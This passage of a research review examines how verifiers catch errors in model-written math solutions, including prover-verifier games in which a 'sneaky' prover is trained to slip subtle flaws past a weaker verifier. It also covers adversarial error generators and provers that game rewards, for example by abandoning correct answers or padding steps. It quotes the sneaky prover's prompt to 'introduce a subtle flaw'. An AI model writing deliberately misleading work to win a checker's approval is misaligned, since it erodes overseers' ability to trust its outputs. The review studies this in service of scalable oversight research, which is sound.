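All of these types are on the list, and every checker had a separate check for each. GPT-4.1 on its own still accepted every wrong state change, though it rejected every contradictory verdict. Hu and colleagues think that omissions and misordered steps are hard for a language model because it has to detect that something is missing from text that otherwise reads smoothly. Mistral caught nearly every error, but it also raised false alarms. For one error type, it did so in 22 percent of the forms that contained a different inserted error. The alias figures are all simple fractions such as 1/6 and 1/2, which suggests that they rest on very few examples.

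A wrong state change, which is a listed error, gets past GPT-4.1 at least as often as any unlisted error could. A prover that already makes this error could collect full reward from this judge without making any unlisted errors, even if unlisted errors get through more often on average than listed ones.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

These rates come from errors that a program inserted, and a checker may perform quite differently on a model's own errors. Wu and colleagues tested this with three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They trained one version of each model on correct worked solutions and tried to teach the other to catch its own errors. In the second version's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

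The inserted multiplication errors covered nearly everything that the models got wrong. For each model, the researchers took 100 solutions with errors from the version trained on correct work, and drew 10,000 inserted errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. The draws included the exact wrong step for 95.3 percent of Qwen2.5's solutions, 99.0 percent of Gemma 3's and 96.0 percent of Llama 3.2's. Some of these matches must be luck, given 10,000 draws per solution and changes such as replacing two digits at random. But in about 70 percent of Qwen's cases, the exact error made up more than 15 percent of the draws.

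The researchers then gave the models solutions that broke off just after the first error and checked whether they flagged it in the next line. In multiplication, Gemma missed 17 percent of the inserted errors and 80 percent of the natural ones, while Qwen missed almost none of the inserted errors and 22 percent of the natural ones. In Sudoku, where the researchers did not measure coverage, Qwen missed 6 percent of the inserted errors and 92 percent of the natural ones. The training improved accuracy in multiplication by less than five points. In Sudoku, it added about ten points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

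Nearly all of the natural multiplication errors matched errors on the list digit for digit, but they were distributed differently. The program inserted errors at random points, whereas a model tends to go wrong at particular steps where it is less reliable. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to this mismatch. Another cause may be that these models were checking work by a closely related model. Whatever leads a model to write 47 × 86 = 4,052 may also lead it to accept 4,052 when checking. Even when Qwen recognized an error, it often wrote the same wrong step again as the correction. A separate verifier, particularly a larger one from another family, might catch more of these errors, but the experiment did not include one.

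The Sudoku work also hints that skill at one type of error did not carry over well to another, held-out type. Wu and colleagues at first inserted only illegal moves, and the models did not learn to correct errors. The researchers then added a second type, in which the model fills a cell that still has several candidates. They give no detection rates for the first version, so the evidence is only suggestive.

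If a similar gap exists for separate verifiers, acceptance rates measured on inserted errors could be badly misleading. Suppose the 5 percent acceptance rate for calculation errors in the earlier example was measured on inserted errors, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of the prover's own calculation errors. Calculation errors would then make up 87 percent of accepted errors after one round of selection, instead of 30 percent, and the uncatalogued share would fall. Training the verifier on the prover's own errors, or on errors that an opponent model learns to write, should narrow the gap. But someone would then have to find and label those errors, and inserting known errors was meant to avoid that work.

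### How many natural errors judges miss

Strong general-purpose models also miss many natural errors. Wang and colleagues tested several as judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions that leading models wrote for recent competition problems. People had marked the wrong steps in each solution. The judges had instructions to report specific defects but no list of error types. GPT-5.4 missed 17 percent of the wrong steps, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 38 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44 percent and Gemma-4-31B 65 percent. Stronger models have since come out and may miss fewer.

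Process reward models, which developers often use in training, seem to do worse. Wang and colleagues cite results reported in Hard2Verify in which the strongest of these models scored between 35 and 60 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of correct steps passed. GPT-5.4 scores 84 on the same measure. High scores on the older ProcessBench may therefore not carry over to harder work. Solutions in ProcessBench average between about 260 and 760 tokens (word fragments), depending on the source of the problems, compared with about 2,000 in Hard2Verify.

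A result from Wang and colleagues bears directly on the argument about repeated selection. They had GPT-OSS-120B read each solution three times. Single readings caught 52 to 55 percent of the wrong steps, and the three together caught 74 percent. If the readings had been independent and every wrong step equally likely to be caught, the three together would have caught about 90 percent.

Some natural errors are thus much harder for this judge than others, as in the earlier example with subtle calculation errors. The scores record only where the errors are, so they can't show whether the hard ones are of familiar types.

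A judge like this also gives different verdicts on the same solution from one reading to the next, so it may reward an error that it rejected before. Training can therefore keep changing how often the prover writes each solution, even if the prover writes no new ones.

### What a list adds

Giving a judge a list of error types helps it find errors of those types. Pham and colleagues asked two models to mark faulty steps with and without the eight categories in the prompt. With the categories, Gemma-4-31B's F1 score rose from 68.8 to 77.5, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.7 to 74.6. Training on labeled examples from about 6,900 solutions helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, even more, raising its score from 49.6 to 71.2.

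However, every faulty step in the test is labeled with one of the same eight categories, so the test can't show whether the list also helps a judge catch other errors or makes the judge more likely to overlook them.

A check of the final answer alone uses no list of errors. Among the *GRACE* solutions that people labeled, 49.5 percent of those with a faulty step still reached the right answer, so such a check would accept them. It would treat the two halves of the catalog almost alike, accepting 47.3 percent of the flawed solutions to logic questions and 51.6 percent of those to questions about facts in a passage. The two kinds of error also rarely occur on the same questions, since at least 97 percent of the errors in each of the four source datasets belong to one half. For both reasons, training against the final answer should do little to shift errors between the halves, though it could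 still change the mix within each.

Pham and colleagues also trained provers against a verifier built on their catalog, which brings *GRACE* closer than the other four studies to the experiment the question calls for. The verifier was a small model trained on the labeled data to mark whether each step was faithful to the passage. With a reward for correct answers alone, a prover with 1.7 billion parameters gave better answers, but the share of its steps that a separate judge rated faithful fell from 67.7 to 63.6 percent. Adding the verifier's score to the reward raised the share to 74.6 percent. Provers with 4 and 8 billion parameters also did best with the combined reward, by smaller margins.

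The measure averages over all steps, so it does not distinguish a prover that made fewer errors of every type from one that only stopped making the listed ones. The judge may also have missed unlisted errors, because it was Qwen3.5-27B, the same model that generated the critiques behind the catalog and helped label the verifier's training data. A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave similar scores, but a Gemma model had also helped with the labeling.

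## Sneaky provers in legibility training

Researchers can also train a verifier on errors that an opponent model has learned to write, rather than inserting errors themselves. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 to make solutions easier to check. When they trained a model only to get correct answers to grade-school math problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately than the original model's. The researchers therefore trained a prover to convince a much smaller verifier, hoping that people would also find its solutions easier to check. The opponent, a "sneaky" prover, wrote errors meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses.

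### How the game works

The researchers combined the problems that Cobbe and colleagues used with 100,000 generated with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover.

Each round begins with the verifier. In round 0, it learns from the original model's solutions, whose errors are honest mistakes. In later rounds, solutions by the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these. The verifier gives each solution a score V. Training compares a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, and maximizes

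log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88, and training pushes it higher still.

A program decides whether a solution is correct by checking its final answer. The verifier has no error catalog. The closest equivalent is the set of wrong solutions in its training data, which includes the sneaky prover's latest successes from round 1 on.

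The prover then trains against the finished verifier, with a prompt telling it whether to be helpful or sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues tried several rewards, and the one that worked best puts the verifier's approval ahead of the assigned role. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1 in either role. For a solution above the average, the sneaky prover's reward is the adjusted score if the answer is wrong and the negative of that score if it is right.

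For example, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above the average gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.5, and a correct one with the same score gives it −0.5. A wrong solution that scores below the average gives it −1. The sneaky prover therefore does better with a fairly convincing correct solution than with an unconvincing wrong one. This may affect the kind of error it makes, since a prover that already writes convincing correct solutions can produce a wrong one by changing one small thing.

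Both models return to their original weights before the next round, and only the verifier's training data changes. A sneaky prover in round 3 has learned nothing from rounds 0 to 2, but its verifier has been trained on what worked in those rounds. Comparing rounds therefore shows how errors change once the verifier has learned from previous ones. This differs from the earlier argument about repeated selection, in which the verifier stays the same while the prover trains for longer.

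### Later verifiers were harder to fool

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps in each new round. This slowdown could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds. The first attacker had the reward described above. The second had a stricter version, with a fixed penalty of −2 for any correct answer. The third was an ordinary prover, rewarded only with the verifier's score.

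None of these attackers succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after round 0 when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of them, including the ordinary prover, succeeded until round 4.

The two sneaky attackers succeeded if 95 percent of their answers were wrong and these wrong solutions scored, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The ordinary prover succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20 percent. An attacker that failed by these standards may still have found individual errors that the verifier accepted.

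Even so, the result is evidence that a verifier's skill can carry over to errors it has not seen. The attackers could make any kind of mistake, so if some type of error unlike those in the training data had been easy to find and had reliably got past the larger verifier, they would probably have found it. But they worked only on grade-school problems, which offer fewer ways to go wrong than harder mathematics.

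The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered, as a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. This fits the previous section's suggestion that a model may accept a wrong product it would have written itself.

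In theory, the game can end with no accepted errors left to classify. Kirchner and colleagues analyze equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. They prove that, if the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, the game is in such an equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them and rejects every wrong solution. Real training doesn't guarantee this outcome, and the researchers say they have no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

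### Evidence that the flaws became subtler

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each wrong solution to see how these solutions changed across rounds. The lowest rating in a solution stayed very low in every round, so GPT-4 could still find at least one clear flaw. The average rating rose, which suggests that the rest of the solution had become sounder.

Suppose a solution has five portions, and GPT-4 rates each sound portion 0.9 and each flawed one 0.1. The average is 0.42 with three flawed portions and 0.74 with one, while the lowest rating is 0.1 in both cases. With one flawed portion out of ten, the average is 0.82, so the average can also rise because the prover writes more correct text around the same flaw. Neither the average nor the lowest rating depends on the type of error.

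The evidence from people is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have raised accuracy, so it can't explain the fall, but fatigue could. In the same pilot, though, accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of solutions from an ordinary prover, which is some evidence against a general decline.

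The main study was much larger, with 75 people and almost 16,000 judgments, but it included no sneaky solutions. People judged the helpful prover's solutions, both correct and wrong, faster and more accurately in later rounds. These results are weak evidence about optimized errors, because the helpful prover loses reward for a convincing wrong solution.

In both studies, people only marked solutions as right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this practice in research on overseeing AI systems, because a judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the actual error. It provides worked solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. Similar annotations of the sneaky solutions would have shown which types of flaw people missed.

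### The published errors

Kirchner and colleagues published four wrong solutions with high verifier scores, and OpenAI published two more sneaky solutions in its account of the work. None is labeled with an error type, but the problems are simple enough that the errors can be classified by hand.

| Problem | Round | What goes wrong | Answer given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a third exam | 0 | 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33 | 33 minutes | 45 minutes |
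| Glasses of lemonade left | 1 | Rambles about the wording and the seller's motives | No clear answer | 48 |
| Age of Shawna's father | 1 | 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 | 45 |
| Each person's share of the cost of paint | 3 | 1150 / 400 = 3.25 | $100 | $75 |
| Trees needed for firewood | 3 | Counts 14 days from November 1 through February 28, and 70 / 75 = 16.67 | 17 | 8 |
| Age of Shawna's father | 3 | Multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's | 75 | 45 |

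The exam solution follows the right plan but gets three calculations wrong. The paint solution gets only one wrong. It adds up the area correctly, then divides 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that number. Both solutions contain arithmetic slips, but the paint solution is the clearest example of a subtler one, because a verifier has to catch a single division with a plausible result.

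The firewood solution is also from round 3, and its errors are obvious. It gives November 11 days, apparently because it is the eleventh month, and leaves out December and January. It then wrongly subtracts 11 from 28, and gets 14 instead of 17. The correct count is 120 days. Later it divides 70 by 75 and gets more than 16. The verifier gave this solution a high score even though the data from earlier rounds probably contained plenty of bad arithmetic.

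The problem about Shawna's father appears in rounds 1 and 3. In round 1, the solver makes a multiplication slip. In round 3, it multiplies correctly but uses the wrong relation, even though it has just stated the right one. A checker that looks only at the calculations would catch the first error and miss the second, but both are in the two-type catalog of slips and misreadings used earlier.

Li and colleagues would probably call an 11-day November a fabricated fact, which is in the same catalog. By that catalog, it is neither a slip nor a misreading.

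The lemonade solution is the only one of the six that would be hard to place on most lists of errors. It contains a remark that lemonade is a sweet drink and speculation about pressure from the seller's relatives, but no proper calculation of how many glasses are left. The prover produced a similarly odd solution in an experiment with a verifier one ten-thousandth of its size. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, it repeated phrases about "useful concepts" and "useful notations" many times, then answered 385 dollars.

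Both examples come from early in the game, the first from the beginning of round 1 and the second from round 0. They are what we would expect if provers shift to errors outside the catalog, since the prover found something its verifier had probably never had to judge. The published samples from later rounds contain nothing as strange. One explanation is that a verifier can easily recognize such text once it has trained on it, but can't learn to catch every wrong division without doing the division.

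According to OpenAI, each exploit stops working once it is added to the verifier's training data, so the prover is "forced to explore different strategies in every round". But different strategies may still involve the same type of error. Arithmetic slips appear in the published samples from rounds 0, 1 and 3, so that type persisted even if particular versions of it did not.

The researchers chose the six solutions as illustrations, and six are too few to estimate how common each type of error was. The researchers also report no counts by type for any round or for the original model's honest mistakes, so readers can't tell whether the share of slips changed.

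The sneaky prover's prompt also influenced what it wrote. The prompt included instructions to "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution" and to keep the explanation as coherent as possible, with a warning to expect negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The prompt was the same in every round, so it can't by itself explain a change between rounds, but it does favor one small flaw in an otherwise good solution over stranger errors. A prover without such a prompt might make different errors.

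### An optimized error that matches an honest one

Later work on these games has added little about types of error. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a separate model planted the bugs in programs beforehand, so the provers argued about errors but did not choose them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee) includes sneaky solutions from the beginning and end of training and an honest mistake on the same problem.

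Their version separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. They first train a solver to answer correctly. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work so that it is easy to check. The translator also has a sneaky role, where it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

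In the published problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The correct answer is 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 126, wrote "hold on a minute", and then added 42 twice, for a total of 210. It also wrote that the verifier would be convinced. After eight rounds of training, it stopped at 126 and left out the last addition.

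The solver had made the same mistake before any training, when it had no verifier to fool. On this problem, optimization led the sneaky translator to replace an unusual error with an ordinary one, so a person reading the final version could not tell from the error whether the model was trying to mislead.

The helpful translator's solution from round 8 also leaves out the last addition. It works out 42 and 126 and then gives 168 as the answer. The correct and the wrong solution therefore have the same steps and differ mainly in the final number. To tell them apart, the verifier has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition itself.

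This evidence comes from only one problem. Kim and Lee give no verifier scores for the samples, no counts by type and no tests with people. They also repeated the original game with a single prover, but stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. They published no solutions from that run.

### Style as a rival explanation

The verifier in these games may have learned to tell the two provers apart instead of finding errors. From round 1 on, its training data includes solutions by the helpful prover, which are mostly correct, and by the sneaky prover, which are mostly wrong. If the two provers write differently, the verifier can predict correctness from the writing without checking the mathematics. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions doesn't prevent this, since most of the correct ones can still come from the helpful prover.

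To test whether the roles were easy to tell apart, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier after every 400 training steps to predict which role had written a solution. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round.

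A classifier this small is unlikely to follow the reasoning, and the researchers conclude that it relied mostly on surface features, which they don't identify. With the stricter reward, which penalizes every correct answer from the sneaky prover, the roles remained easy to tell apart in all rounds, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these two results are connected, because a verifier that can rely on style is under less pressure to learn about correctness.

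Other learned judges have this weakness. *DynaCF* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, often favor length, formatting, confident wording or stock phrases over quality, and that training against them can amplify these biases.

Yet a model does not necessarily use every clue in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examines a dataset whose correct answers are real text and whose wrong answers are model-written, so the two are detectably different. A model trained on this data did not rely on the difference measurably more than one trained on a version that neutralized it. The model was choosing answers, not scoring solutions as a verifier does, and more training might increase its reliance on the difference. Still, the result means that a high AUC shows only that a verifier could have used style.

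If the verifier did use it, some of the evidence for subtler flaws would need to be reinterpreted. The sneaky prover might need more steps in later rounds because it has to learn to write like the helpful one, rather than because errors the verifier accepts are harder to find. Clearer writing with fewer digressions could also raise GPT-4's average rating of a solution even if the decisive error stayed the same.

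Training against a verifier that judges only by style would leave the mix of error types unchanged, because such a verifier accepts a slip as readily as a misreading if the writing looks right.

One test by Kirchner and colleagues suggests that the verifier learned more than the style of each role. They gave each round's verifier solutions written only by that round's helpful prover, half of them correct and half wrong, and had it pick the best. The verifier chose a correct solution more often in later rounds. But the helpful prover also changed from round to round, so its wrong solutions may have become easier to spot.

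### A prover rewarded only for approval

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the whole game with an ordinary prover. This is closer to how developers usually train models, and it bears more directly on whether an ordinary prover makes errors outside the verifier's catalog. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct, then added its correct and incorrect solutions to the verifier's training data.

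The original model had done fairly well on these problems, so the prover was giving wrong answers to many that it could have solved. An ordinary prover may abandon correct solutions if the verifier is weak enough, as in the earlier example where reward rises while accuracy falls. The prover generally took longer to reach this point in later rounds, and larger verifiers generally needed fewer rounds to become robust to it. But the verifiers did not always become more robust to sneaky attackers.

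There are no published examples of the wrong solutions from this version of the game. They would be especially useful because this prover's training did not favor subtle flaws over obvious ones, or familiar mistakes over strange ones, as long as the verifier gave the solution a high score.

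## Generators trained to write subtle mathematical errors

Kirchner and colleagues trained a sneaky prover so that another model's solutions would be easier to check. Other researchers build generators for the errors themselves, usually to train a verifier. Some of these generators must write whatever type of error the researchers name, while others can make almost any mistake, so they provide quite different evidence about errors outside a catalog.

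### Errors written to order

*Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) prompts models to write wrong answers containing a specified type of error. The five types, adapted from a classification of programming students' mistakes, are slips, gaps in knowledge, misconceptions, choosing the wrong procedure, and "structural blindness", or losing track of how the parts of a problem interact. No opposing model, such as a verifier, is trained on the answers.

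In a pilot, GPT-5 received definitions of five error types and the correct answers to 20 mathematics and science questions. For each question, it had to write one answer containing each type of error. Yang and Li judged that 18 of the 100 answers did not contain the requested type of error, including 10 of the 20 that should have shown structural blindness. When GPT-5 judged the answers, it found only 8 that did not contain the requested type.

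The main experiment compared nine procedures, each with three sets of models. Depending on the combination, between 50 and 71 percent of the answers were wrong in the requested way. Slips, misconceptions and wrong procedures had average success rates of 77 to 92 percent. The rate for structural blindness ranged from 30 to 75 percent, and the rate for gaps in knowledge never exceeded 35 percent, partly because the scoring excluded 376 otherwise acceptable answers for phrases such as "I'm not sure". One person labeled all the answers and knew which type of error each one was supposed to show.

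A catalog can therefore list error types that are rare in the training data built from it. If a researcher requests equal numbers of all five types, the data may contain many slips but few real cases of structural blindness. The verifier might then miss structural blindness as often as an unlisted type, even though it is listed. Screening the data with a model may not help much. When GPT-5 checked 100 of its own drafts, it kept 92, and the valid share rose only from 62 to 65 percent.

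Yang and Li published five errors, one of each type, for a question about an integral in complex analysis. One problem can therefore give rise to all five types, as the argument about selection requires. Three of the errors lead to the same wrong answer, 0, so the final answer alone doesn't reveal the type.

### A choice of five types

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, let the generator choose from a list and gave it an opponent. Both the generator and the opponent, called the critic, start from the same model with 7 billion parameters. The generator receives a problem, a partial solution and a correct next step. It picks one of five types of error and rewrites the step to match:

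- logical errors, such as counting wrongly in a systematic way
- calculation errors, such as an incorrect simplification
- misunderstanding the conditions, for example by using only some of them
- using incorrect rules, formulas or properties
- taking an incorrect approach, for which the only example is an incomplete solution

The generator always chooses an error type from this list, but the error it writes may not be of that type. To prepare the generator, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 explain real wrong steps, from data that Lightman and colleagues collected, as errors of one of the five types, with no option for steps that fitted none of them. The game also doesn't check whether a rewritten step matches the type the generator chose, and the results of Yang and Li suggest that many would not.

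The game uses a solver model to check whether the altered step is wrong. The solver tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if the solver succeeds in at least 75 percent of attempts from the original and never from the altered version. This test needs no human labels, but it leaves out errors that the solver notices and repairs, and it could include a correct step that happens to confuse the solver. The result also depends on chance: with four attempts, for example, a step from which the solver succeeds 30 percent of the time would still produce no successes about a quarter of the time.

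The generator earns 1 point if the step passes this test and the critic accepts it, and loses 1 point otherwise. At first, the critic accepted 20.6 percent of the generator's valid errors. After the generator had trained for one round, the same critic accepted 32.5 percent, but a critic that had also trained for a round accepted only 13.2 percent.

The rise to 32.5 percent shows that a generator can get more errors past a fixed verifier while using only the listed error types, at least by its own labels. It may have learned which of the five types the verifier misses, or how to write subtler errors of each type. The generator names a type for every error, so Chen and colleagues could easily have counted the errors of each type, but they report no counts.

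The critic improved too. Its accuracy on a version of ProcessBench with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps rose from 70.8 percent to 76.8 after one round and 77.7 after two. Accuracy also rose on PRM800K and DeltaBench, but the separate scores for correct and wrong steps are more informative.

| Critic | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | PRM800K: correct steps passed | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps passed |
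|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models, unlike the short ones in the game. On these, the critic became more accurate overall but accepted 47 percent of errors, up from 36 percent. The original critic had caught more errors partly because it rejected steps too readily, including over half of the correct ones.

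More training against the generator did not always help. In one version of the second round, the critic trained on errors from a generator whose errors it already usually caught, and its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting and avoided it by pairing the generator with the older, weaker critic.

### Any wrong step that a program can recognize

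In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) let the generator rewrite a correct step in any way, without a list of errors. The generator receives 1 point for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a correct step. Half of the verifier's training data is correct steps, and the other half is wrong steps written by current and earlier versions of the generator. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

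A rule-based program compares the new step with the original and decides whether the new step is wrong. The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original and differ from it by at most 35 percent in a character-by-character comparison. At least half of the names, numbers and operators that appear in either step must appear in both. The program then looks for mathematical faults, such as a changed value, division by zero, a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold, or inconsistent units.

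These rules limit the generator to small, local errors. It gains nothing by following a wrong plan for several steps, or by rambling about lemonade as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover did, so the verifier isn't trained on such errors.

The study follows the generator's errors on one problem through training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator counted three odd faces instead of two. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number. After 3,000, it correctly found the chance of a 2 in each case, 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged them with equal weight and got 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an odd first roll is half as likely as an even one.

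Under the two-type catalog used earlier, the first error is a slip, the second is a misreading and the third fits neither type, which is the order one would expect if errors move outside the catalog. But Chen and colleagues' list includes all three. The second and third steps also differ from the correct step printed with them by far more than 35 percent, so they are probably altered versions of other steps. If so, the errors may have changed because different steps allow different errors, regardless of what the verifier had learned.

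Juneja and colleagues found that the trained verifier repeatedly accepted solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions. In one of these solutions, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than the generator, used the alternating series test to conclude that the series with terms (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges. The test requires signs that alternate from term to term, but the signs of this series come in runs. Each run adds or subtracts about 2, so the series diverges. The researchers also missed part of the error, since their comment on the example describes the series as conditionally convergent.

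Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator was too small to write errors of this kind. The program tests whether a theorem's conditions hold, but the test is useless if the generator never misapplies a theorem. If they are right, the generator's ability limited the verifier's training data, much as a written catalog would, and a more capable prover could make errors outside those limits from the start. Consistent with this, a larger generator improved the results more than a larger verifier did.

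A generator could also narrow the training data by writing the same successful error over and over. The study offers a proof that this can't happen, but the proof shows only that a penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the probability of every output above zero, and that probability can be extremely small. The researchers set the weights of both this penalty and a bonus for variety to 0.01. If two errors were equally common at first, and a fixed verifier always missed one and always caught the other, the optimal generator would then write the missed one e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as often. Removing the bonus for variety lowered accuracy by about four points when the verifier guided another model's solutions, so variety may matter in practice, but the study reports no counts of error types.

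The finished verifier helped four models choose their next steps on five sets of exam and competition problems. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival trained verifier, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which is unlike the training problems. The gains in their printed scores are smaller, about 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench, and the gain of about 5 points is on OlympiadBench, another unfamiliar set. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the verifier did no better than its rival. What it learned from the generator seems to have helped mainly on unfamiliar problems.

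Like Pham and colleagues, the researchers trained a prover against their verifier. They rewarded Gemma-3-12B for correct final answers and for the verifier's scores on each step. It reached 86.8 percent accuracy on MATH500 and 58.6 percent on JEEBench, compared with 80.0 and 48.2 percent when they rewarded only final answers.

They did not classify the errors that remained. A count of misapplied theorems before and after training would have been especially useful, since the verifier accepts at least some of them. The reward also adds up the scores of all the steps, so the prover could increase its reward by writing more steps. A catalog of mathematical errors would not include this fault.

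### Whole solutions, sorted into two types

Of these studies, *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave its generator the most freedom, and it is the only one to count a trained generator's errors by type. In its Hide and Seek Game, one model with 4 billion parameters plays two roles. As Sneaky, it writes a complete wrong solution. As Diagnosis, it compares this solution with the correct answer and reports what went wrong. A separate, fixed model then uses the report to try to correct the solution.

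The game combines a main and a secondary goal in each reward with the formula

max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

Sneaky's main goal is a wrong answer, and the secondary one is to defeat the diagnosis and the correction. For a solution of acceptable format and length, the nested formulas work out as follows:

| Outcome | Sneaky's reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.05 at most |
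| Wrong, but Diagnosis notices and the correction works | 0.61 |
| Wrong, Diagnosis notices, but the correction fails | 0.76 |
| Wrong, Diagnosis does not notice, and the correction fails | 0.99 |

Diagnosis can usually tell that an answer is wrong by comparing it with the correct one. It has a harder time explaining the error well enough for the other model to fix it, which pushes Sneaky toward errors that are hard to explain. An ordinary verifier has no answer key, so a prover facing one only needs errors that are hard to notice.

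Zou and colleagues compared this generator with two others trained from the same model. One had no opponent and earned reward only for wrong answers of the right format and length. The other also had to fool a general-purpose reward model that did not learn during the game. This second setup resembles a single round of Kirchner and colleagues' game.

They then checked the three generators' wrong answers for two flaws. In a "result shift", the reasoning is correct and only the final answer is wrong. In "explicit contamination", the reasoning contains an obvious mistake or a hint that reveals the error. An answer can have both flaws or neither. Five models also tried to diagnose and correct the answers, and the last column gives the models' average failure rate.

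| Generator's opponent | Result shift | Explicit mistake or hint | Neither | Failed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | roughly 20–40% | just over half | 27% |
| Fixed rater | roughly 22–28% | 94.6% | 5.4% at most | 39% |
| Diagnosis | 7.4% at most | 7.4% at most | 92.6% | 56% |

The ranges and limits follow from the percentages that the researchers report, which do not give every combination.

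The generator almost stopped producing these two flaws when it faced an opponent that learned to explain them. Its answers had neither flaw on 87 of the 94 test problems (92.6 percent), compared with about half for the generator that had no opponent. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to the choice of problems, but each method may have had only one training run.

### What "neither" could contain

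This is the closest result to a measured shift toward errors outside a list, but the list is very different from a verifier's catalog. It has only two types of error, and Zou and colleagues wrote it afterwards to describe the weaknesses of the other two generators, so their own generator was likely to do well on this measure. Diagnosis was never trained on the list, so the types it learned to catch can only be inferred from which errors disappeared.

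They also did not examine what kinds of error the 87 answers contained. The errors could include slips, misreadings and misused theorems in any proportion, and all might fit the catalogs that other researchers use.

Explicit contamination is also defined by how easy an error is to see. If a generator learned to hide a slip like 5 × 9 = 40 in a long calculation, its answer would be reclassified from "explicit mistake" to "neither", but the error would still be an arithmetic slip. The fall in explicit mistakes could therefore mean that listed errors became subtler. The fall in result shifts, from 31.9 percent to at most 7.4 percent, is better evidence that the kind of error changed, because a result shift is defined by where the error occurs. But the generator might only have moved a wrong number from the final line to an earlier one.

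Even without an opponent, a prover might also make fewer obvious errors simply because it gets better at mathematics during training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares 15 models and finds that weaker ones make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which verifiers easily reject.

The correction rates don't quite fit the explanation that the two flaws make errors easy to fix. Nearly all the answers by the generator trained against the fixed rater had at least one of the flaws, compared with about half of those by the generator with no opponent. Yet the first generator's answers were harder to correct, with a failure rate of 39 percent compared with 27 percent for the second's. So some errors without either flaw must have been easy to fix, or some with an "obvious" mistake must have been fairly hard.

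Zou and colleagues also chose the version of their generator whose errors were hardest to correct. If they did not do the same for the other two generators, some of their generator's lead in failed corrections comes from that choice.

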